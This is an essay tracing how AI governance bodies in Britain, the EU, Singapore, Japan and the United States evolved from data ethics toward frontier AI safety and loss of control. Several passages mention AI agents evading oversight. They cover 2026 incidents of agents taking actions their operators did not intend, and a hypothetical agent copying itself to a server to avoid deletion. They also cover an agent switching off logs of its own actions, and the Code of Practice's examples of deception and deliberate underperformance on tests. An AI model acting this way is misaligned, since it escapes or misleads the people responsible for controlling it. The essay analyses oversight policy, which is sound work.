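The board closed on 9 September without a public announcement. The Record revealed the closure later that month in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. Lawrence said he had "strong suspicions" about the decision and that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand. Another former member said officials had told the board in August. In future, the department would pick individual experts from a pool when a project needed advice.

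DSIT replied that it had appointed the members for a fixed term and was now "tapping into a broader group of expertise". The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), a blog post of warm tributes from four former members, gave the same explanation, though one of them, Marion Oswald, called the change a "disbanding". The fixed term explains why the members left, but not why ministers appointed no successors.

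A pool is more flexible than a board and may well offer better expertise on a narrow question, but officials choose what to ask it. A board that meets regularly and publishes minutes can raise issues nobody asked about, as this one did when it questioned the meaning of "safety".

Former members disagreed with the government about priorities as well as procedure. One told Computer Weekly (*UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*) that existential risks were an easy subject because they spared ministers "the detail of what is happening now". This is plausible, since a review of a department's welfare software is more likely to embarrass the government than tests of an American company's model. But it is a guess about motive, and nobody has produced a document to support it.

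Lawrence made a more precise objection, that even someone who accepts the idea of AGI still has to decide what to do about it now "in terms of regulation and governance". The Taskforce answered part of this by hiring researchers and testing models, but neither it nor the government had an answer on regulation.

The Record also objected that existing national authorities already covered cyberattacks and biological threats. This is a fair point about misuse, where the Taskforce risked duplicating their work, but it does not apply to loss of control, which no British authority covered.

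The best evidence against blaming the closure on frontier AI is a former senior official's account of a much longer decline at the Centre. By the time the Centre had reached its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". Staff had expected the Centre to leave government or gain a statutory footing, and neither happened. A former board member added that central government had not widely adopted the transparency standard and that ministers had failed to promote it in the March 2023 white paper, before Sunak took up AI safety.

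### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, a permanent home for the Taskforce's work, in the week before the Bletchley Park summit of 1 and 2 November 2023. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The summit's declaration on frontier risks had 29 signatories, including the United States and China. Sunak held back from legislation, asking how the government could write laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

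Three months later, in February 2024, the Centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a name ministers thought would "more accurately reflect its mission", according to the UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. Ministers dropped the Office for AI's separate brand at the same time, UKAuthority reported. The two teams had divided present and long-term risks between them in the 2021 Strategy.

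Ministers later told Parliament that the Centre's remit had not changed with its name, but its staff appears to have shrunk. The Centre reported 46 staff in 2021. At the end of March 2024 it had the equivalent of 32.9 full-time staff, according to a minister's written answer, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (Murray, 2025), though the 2021 figure may count part-time workers differently.

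DSIT broke up the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in January 2025. The unit's farewell post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), describes where each part went. Work on algorithmic transparency and the public sector joined the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services. Assurance work moved to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and research on public attitudes moved to a team working on digital inclusion. The stated aim was to place specialists close to the people promoting AI adoption.

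In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In announcing the change, it emphasised crime and national security and said the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A team that tests models for dangerous capabilities might reasonably leave bias to others, but less than a month earlier the government had dispersed the unit that specialised in it. Regulators such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission kept their powers over discrimination, but no single government body was now responsible for examining AI bias across all the regulators.

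### Where the two bodies stood in late 2026

The Centre no longer exists in any form, and its functions have kept moving. In October 2025 a minister confirmed that the unit was "disbanded as a distinct directorate". On 20 October Murray (2025) told Parliament that the public-sector work had joined the Government Digital Service, but a day later he said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of the Service. These answers are hard to reconcile. The work may have changed after it moved, but the answers do not show how many people still do it. In May 2026 Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported that DSIT had redirected its work on ethics guidance to replace outdated computer systems faster.

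The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, then abolished DSIT. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and the Government Digital Service moved to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (Information Matters, 2026). Some of the Centre's old work therefore returned to a department with the same name as the one that had created it. Ministers had organised their work on AI ethics around data in 2018, but the newsletter noted that the government had not said where data policy would go.

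The Institute has grown since the end of its first year, when it reported having over 30 technical researchers. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said it had more than a hundred technical experts. Jade Leung, whom the Taskforce had hired from OpenAI in 2023, became the Institute's vice-chair in September 2026.

Ministers now routinely discuss loss of control in their statements. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs in September about several incidents that summer in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute had all reported cases. He also cited the Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows more than fivefold in a year and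 almost 150-fold in three years, the period panellists had in mind for the *AI Barometer*. A three-year horizon would therefore no longer exclude such systems.

In October ministers promised to explore adding protections against loss of control to the regime around the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Officials were also working out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents and how companies might report near misses.

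At the end of November the Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister. They warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham told a committee of MPs that people must always keep control of AI systems, and called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The European Parliament had made a similar demand in 2017, but Burnham had advisers who tested models and could tell him how far existing safety methods fell short.

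### Did frontier AI replace data ethics?

If anything absorbed data ethics, it was the drive to get people using AI, which had been one of the Centre's purposes from the start, rather than frontier AI. Money, ministers' attention and at least some of the Centre's staff time did go to frontier AI, and the timing also suggests a link. In five days of September 2023, the Centre's board met for the last time, the Taskforce took its new name and the board closed. But the government also had earlier reasons to neglect the Centre, and the Centre's work continued after its board had gone. Its competition for tools to reduce bias, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, was due to open on 16 October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. When DSIT finally broke up the unit, it gave the three parts to teams that promoted digital services, AI adoption and inclusion, and none to the AI Safety Institute.

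A second possibility is that the two bodies divided the work. The table shows the main government team that would have advised on each of two hypothetical problems as the changes took place. Regulators could act on the first problem throughout.

| Period | Recruitment software that rejects too many women | An AI agent that its operators cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The Centre, in its review of bias | None |
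| Late 2021 | The Centre, through its assurance roadmap | The Office for AI, through its assessments of long-term risk |
| Late 2023 | The Centre, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge | The AI Safety Institute |
| From February 2025 | No specialist body; assurance sits in the AI Opportunities Unit | The AI Security Institute |

This reading fits the period from 2021 to the end of 2024 well. The Centre had never covered loss of control, so that topic did not take over the Centre's place on the agenda. The boundary was also open at first, since the Taskforce included societal harm among its four areas and recruited Rumman Chowdhury from the Centre's board to work on it. But the division was always unequal, and it broke down in early 2025, when the data ethics side lost its specialist body and the frontier AI side announced that it would not focus on bias.

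### What the Institute inherited

The Institute inherited some of the Centre's weaknesses, above all its lack of a statute. The Taskforce called itself a "start-up inside government", but it was part of DSIT, under the department's accounting rules and ministers. The Centre had been in the same position under DCMS, despite the promise of a statute. A body without a statute is easy to create, rename, move or close, and the Taskforce and its successors had four names in under two years.

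It also lacked the power to demand information. Companies promised the Taskforce early access to their models in June 2023, and the arrangement has worked better than sceptics expected. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had also sat on the Centre's board, as saying that once his company gave the Institute access, it was "just instantly running large-scale tests". Clark had an interest in praising a voluntary system, but the Centre had never been able to run such tests.

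Voluntary access is least reliable when the Institute needs it most. A developer might discover in an internal test that its newest agent copied itself to another server to avoid deletion. If the company trusted the Institute, it might share the records that day, but if it was about to release the model, it might prefer to investigate quietly, and the Institute could not ask for records it did not know existed. A legal duty to report near misses would help, but ministers were only beginning to consider one in October 2026. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote a year later. In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". That month, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the Institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation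 grew.

One argument for keeping it this way is that companies may speak more freely to scientists than to inspectors who can fine them. Another is that a law written in 2023 might already be out of date. But a government can give a body a narrow right to information without making it a regulator, as DCMS once considered doing for the Centre.

Few people moved from the Centre to the new body. Apart from Chowdhury, the Taskforce's prominent recruits came from companies, universities and safety organisations, and several stayed when it became the Institute. In the 2021 Strategy, assurance included checking whether AI systems "reliably operate as intended", which would cover much of what the Institute tests. The government also expected assurance to become a valuable industry in which Britain could excel, and in 2025 it put the work in a unit concerned with economic opportunities, separate from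 the people testing frontier models.

In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced support for "AI verification", which checks claims about how companies have developed and tested their systems, and said that some of the field's leading organisations were in Britain. The announcement did not mention the Centre, which had spent its last years trying to build a very similar industry.

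## The EU, Singapore, Japan and the United States: what later institutions inherited

Britain kept data ethics and frontier AI in separate bodies and eventually broke up the older one. The EU turned much of its expert group's advice into law and later added rules for the most capable models. Singapore extended its 2019 framework. Japan and the United States set up AI safety institutes soon after Britain did, but only Japan could draw on earlier guidelines on controllability.

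A later rule may resemble an earlier recommendation without coming from it. The best evidence of influence is a document in which officials cite the earlier work as a reason for what they did. Shared staff, shared sponsors and similar diagrams are weaker evidence.

### How risk levels reached Brussels

In October 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission published its five levels of criticality and asked for an EU-wide regulation based on them. Ursula von der Leyen, about to become president of the European Commission, wanted to propose rules on AI by the following March. Meyer (2019) reports in *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold* that AlgorithmWatch expected the German ideas to reach her. An analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually defends the technology industry, feared they would and called the recommendations a blueprint for failing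 in the digital economy.

The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) mentions the German levels in one sentence, alongside the prototype of Denmark's data ethics seal and Malta's voluntary certification scheme. It cites all three as signs that member states would regulate AI separately if the EU did not act. The German Opinion therefore helped to justify an EU law, but the European Commission did not copy its levels. The White Paper classed applications as either high-risk or not, and an application was normally high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use were risky. Healthcare is a risky sector, for example, but a fault in a hospital's appointment software would not normally justify legislation. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification would be high-risk in any sector.

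The Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published in April 2021, was much closer to the German model. It banned some practices, imposed strict duties on high-risk systems, required transparency for certain others and left the rest alone. Wendehorst, who had co-chaired the German commission, found many of its points "generally reflected" in the proposal. She also warned that the similar-looking risk pyramids should not distract from important differences. The EU proposal let most companies assess their own high-risk products, and it gave people affected by a decision no right to an explanation and no way to enforce the rules themselves.

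There were possible sources other than the German commission. The EU's own expert group had recommended a risk-based approach in June 2019, four months before the German Opinion, as ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* records. Canada's government had also sorted its own automated decisions into four levels, from brief and reversible effects to permanent ones, and required a person to make the final decision at the top two. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which predates the proposal, describes the Canadian and German schemes one after the other, so the people preparing the law had descriptions of both. The German levels were probably one influence among several, but these documents do not show how much influence they had.

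The expert group's influence is much better documented. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) traces the preparatory work to the group's creation in 2018. The White Paper cites the group's guidelines as a basis for its proposed duties on training data, records, information for users, accuracy and human oversight. It also reports that tests of the group's checklist by more than 350 organisations showed that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The 2021 proposal made these duties compulsory for high-risk systems.

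The White Paper did not take up the group's long-term concerns. It limits changes in the law to "clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist". This is a reasonable rule, since legislators can do damage by regulating what they do not understand. But loss of control met neither condition in 2020, because experts disputed whether it was a problem at all and nobody had a proven solution.

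The White Paper also states that "humans determine and programme the goals" an AI system should pursue. Humans also set the goal of the cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it up. Wendehorst's slides list "loss of control" among the risks of AI, but alongside discrimination, manipulation and exploitation, where it most naturally means a person's loss of control over her own affairs.

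### A law about uses and a model without one

The impact assessment described AI as "an emerging general-purpose technology", but the proposal regulated it according to the purpose it was used for. The table applies the successive rules to three systems.

| System | White Paper, 2020 | Proposal, 2021 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that sorts job applications | High-risk in any sector | High-risk | High-risk |
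| Hospital appointment software | Risky sector, harmless use: not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| A large language model that nobody has yet put to a particular use | No sector and no use to assess | No clear place | Separate duties for its developer |

Under the 2021 proposal, a company that turned a language model into recruitment software would have had to meet the high-risk duties. It might have been unable to, because only the model's developer knew how the model had been trained and could change it. The German pyramid had the same gap. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), an analysis of the Act, dates the proposal to before ChatGPT made such models familiar.

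The EU was already working on rules for general-purpose AI when ChatGPT was released, and the chatbot probably made that work more urgent. France, which chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2022, had proposed a definition of general-purpose AI before the release. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release and too soon for ChatGPT to have inspired it. These dates do not quite fit the account in *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), which says the EU felt pressured to add general-purpose AI after the surprising arrival of large language models in late 2022.

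The European Parliament then defined general-purpose systems differently from the Council, as *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows. The Council's definition covered systems that the provider *intended* to perform generally applicable functions, such as recognising images or answering questions. Parliament instead included a system if people *could* use it for many applications it was not specifically designed for. Suppose a company sells a model for writing advertisements, and customers discover that it also writes software that breaks into computers. The company could argue under the Council's definition that it never intended anything so general, but its intentions would not matter under Parliament's. Parliament also added duties for the developers of foundation models.

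Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023. They kept the classification of uses and put general-purpose AI on what *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls "a parallel governance track". Developers of general-purpose models have to document them and respect copyright. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to CSET (2025), that is 100 times the level at which a model counts as general-purpose.

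A threshold based on the number of calculations used in training applies before anyone has chosen a use, so it avoids the problem that made the earlier drafts fail. But it is a crude measure of danger. If, hypothetically, better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model just above the threshold this year could be matched next year by one well below it. The Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold and designate models below it, but officials would first have to notice what those models can do.

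### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 explaining how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act. CSET explains that signatories whose models carry systemic risk must always assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

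The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists possible sources of loss of control, including resistance to having goals changed, self-replication and deception. It counts a model as deceptive if it detects a test and deliberately underperforms. It also treats a model that copies itself out of secure storage as a possible "insider threat", like a disgruntled employee. The chapter lists discriminatory bias alongside "misalignment with human intent" as a harmful tendency, so developers have to consider the two together, although committees had mostly treated them separately.

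A developer planning to release a model that manages companies' servers might write a scenario in which the model switches off the logs of its own actions because they slow it down. The developer would set in advance the highest rate it would accept, perhaps one case in 10,000 runs. It would then use a replica of the servers to give the model tasks that are easier with the logs off. If the model switched them off in 30 of 10,000 runs, the developer would have to fix the problem and test again before release. This is far more demanding than the stop-button question in the EU expert group's 2020 checklist.

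But the developer chooses the acceptable rate. If it had chosen one in 100, the same model would have passed. CSET notes that setting the criteria in advance at least prevents a company from relaxing them just before a launch. It also criticises how little developers have to publish, since outsiders often won't be able to see which criteria a company chose.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that the Code's definition is too incomplete for consistent oversight. For example, the Code refers to people losing the ability to "reliably" control a model, but inspectors might disagree about whether a model that obeys 999 of every 1,000 commands to stop meets that standard. The paper adds that most existing frameworks focus on misaligned models. People might also lose control because of how a company uses its models, for instance if it gives thousands of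 agents jobs that no remaining employee knows how to do.

The danger described in the Code closely resembles the one in the footnote on self-improving AI that the EU expert group deleted in 2019, but there is no good evidence that the footnote led to the Code's wording. The Code cites the Act and "international approaches" as the sources for its list of risks, not the expert group. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on bridging near-term and long-term concerns, now chairs the Act's Scientific Panel, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). His appointment shows that such concerns have become respectable in Brussels, but it does not explain how they entered the Code.

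### The newer rules took effect first

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

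The Commission has stronger powers than the UK's AI Security Institute but fewer people to test models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The British institute reported more than a hundred technical experts. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

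By November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic about that year's safety incidents. Uuk reports that it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. No data ethics body in 2018 could have required companies to answer such questions. That month, three organisations and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check the companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

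The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses, which descend most directly from the early ethics work. They were due to apply from August 2026. Parliament voted in June to delay them, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (summary of the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the original deadline.

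The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the dates changed because companies first needed technical standards and guidelines. Until December 2027, job applicants rejected by biased software must rely mainly on older laws against discrimination and on data protection law.

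The same amendment added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has been in force since 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine banned practices. The list does not include the use of systems that people cannot control, which Metzinger had wanted as a red line. The page still uses the example of someone unfairly turned down for a job or a public benefit to explain why AI needs rules.

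### Singapore: from watching agents to limiting them

The influence of early work on later work is clearest in Singapore, because the same agency kept revising its own work. In 2020 it published a self-assessment guide to accompany the Model Framework. More than 60 organisations contributed to the guide, according to the study for the EU's impact assessment. In 2022 IMDA launched AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to test their own systems. Its software measured fairness, robustness and how far a model's results could be explained, while companies answered questions about their procedures for human oversight. A bank could measure whether its software treated men and women differently, but could only describe how its staff would step in if the software went wrong.

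In 2024 Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The Centre had opened two years earlier to work on technologies for trust, including ways to share data without exposing it, so even the safety institute grew partly out of work on data.

Singapore's treatment of autonomy changed most in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which IMDA launched in January 2026. The 2020 edition of the original framework addressed how closely a person should watch a system's decisions. The new framework advises companies to first limit what an agent can do, including which tools and data it can reach, and then choose the points at which it needs a person's approval.

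If the online shop from the 2020 edition now let an agent order stock, the old matrix would have the shop rate the likely harm and perhaps have an employee monitor the orders. Under the new framework, the shop might also cap the agent's spending, keep it out of the payroll system and require approval for any order above 10,000 Singapore dollars. The cap would limit the damage if the agent found a way to increase sales that nobody foresaw.

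The framework also warns that people come to trust an agent too much after it has performed well for a while, a risk companies could ignore under the 2020 matrix. But the framework is voluntary and mainly addresses companies that deploy agents. Limits on an agent's access also work only if the agent cannot get around them.

### Japan: a link without the heading

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which belongs to the economy ministry. The experts who wrote about controllability in 2017, however, had advised the communications ministry. The economy ministry's 2018 guidelines on AI contracts, which the EU study summarises, instead dealt with matters such as who owns a trained model. They set aside "strong AI" and covered only "weak AI", because that was the kind in practical use.

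Published documents nevertheless link the controllability draft to the institute. In April 2024 the two ministries published joint *AI Guidelines for Business*, which merged and updated several earlier texts, including the 2017 draft. That September the institute based its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* partly on those guidelines. The guide lists ten subjects for evaluators to examine, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security, robustness and unintended use.

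Controllability is not one of the ten, though an evaluator might still find control problems under robustness or unintended use. The guide was also for systems built on language models, which in 2024 mostly answered questions. But the 2017 draft had told developers to consider whether a shutdown would work, and the institute inherited that test less clearly than it inherited the communications ministry's habit of writing practical guidance.

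### The United States: from standards to national security

The 2016 White House report led to no standing body, and no later administration created a lasting federal council on data ethics. The work went instead to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In its 2020 session, Congress passed a law requiring NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI.

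Like the European guidelines, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) covers bias, privacy and transparency. Under safety, it also mentions the ability to shut down or modify systems that depart from their intended behaviour. This may have been easier for a standards agency to include than for an ethics committee, because engineers routinely ask how a machine fails and how to stop it.

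The Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, the same week as the Bletchley summit. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department made the Center the main contact for industry on voluntary testing and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The department also asked the Center to assess foreign AI systems.

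Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months earlier, also in favour of national security. The word "demonstrable" creates the same difficulty as the EU's 2020 demand for clearly identified problems. Testers can already demonstrate that a model helps with a cyberattack, but by the time anyone can demonstrate a serious loss of control, it may be too late to prepare for it.

California went further than the federal government. Its law SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes. The White House had decided in 2016 that superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. But in October 2026 President Trump announced a federal task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of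 national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

### How strong the links are

The table separates the EU's rules on uses from its rules on models, because they have different origins.

| Early frame | Later institution or rule | Kept | Added | Evidence for a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's requirements for trustworthy AI, 2019 | AI Act's rules on high-risk uses | Human oversight, transparency, accuracy | Legal force and fines | Strong: the Commission cites the group's work |
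| German levels of criticality, 2019 | AI Act's four levels of risk | Stricter duties for greater potential harm | Lists of banned and high-risk uses | Moderate: the Commission cites the levels, but there were other models |
| EU expert group's draft footnote on self-improving AI, 2018 | Code of Practice on loss of control, 2025 | Concern about AI that escapes its designers' intentions | Tests, criteria for release, reports of incidents | Weak: similar content, but no citation |
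| Singapore's Model Framework, 2019 and 2020 | AI Verify and the 2026 framework for agents | Voluntary, practical advice for companies | Testing tools and limits on what agents can reach | Strong: same agency and a continuing series |
| Japan's draft on controllability, 2017 | AI Safety Institute's evaluation guide, 2024 | Practical guidance on risks | Tests for systems built on language models | Moderate: linked through the 2024 business guidelines, but without controllability as a heading |
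| White House report, 2016 | NIST's institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Interest in safety engineering | Tests of frontier models, a focus on national security | Weak: similar aims, but no direct line |
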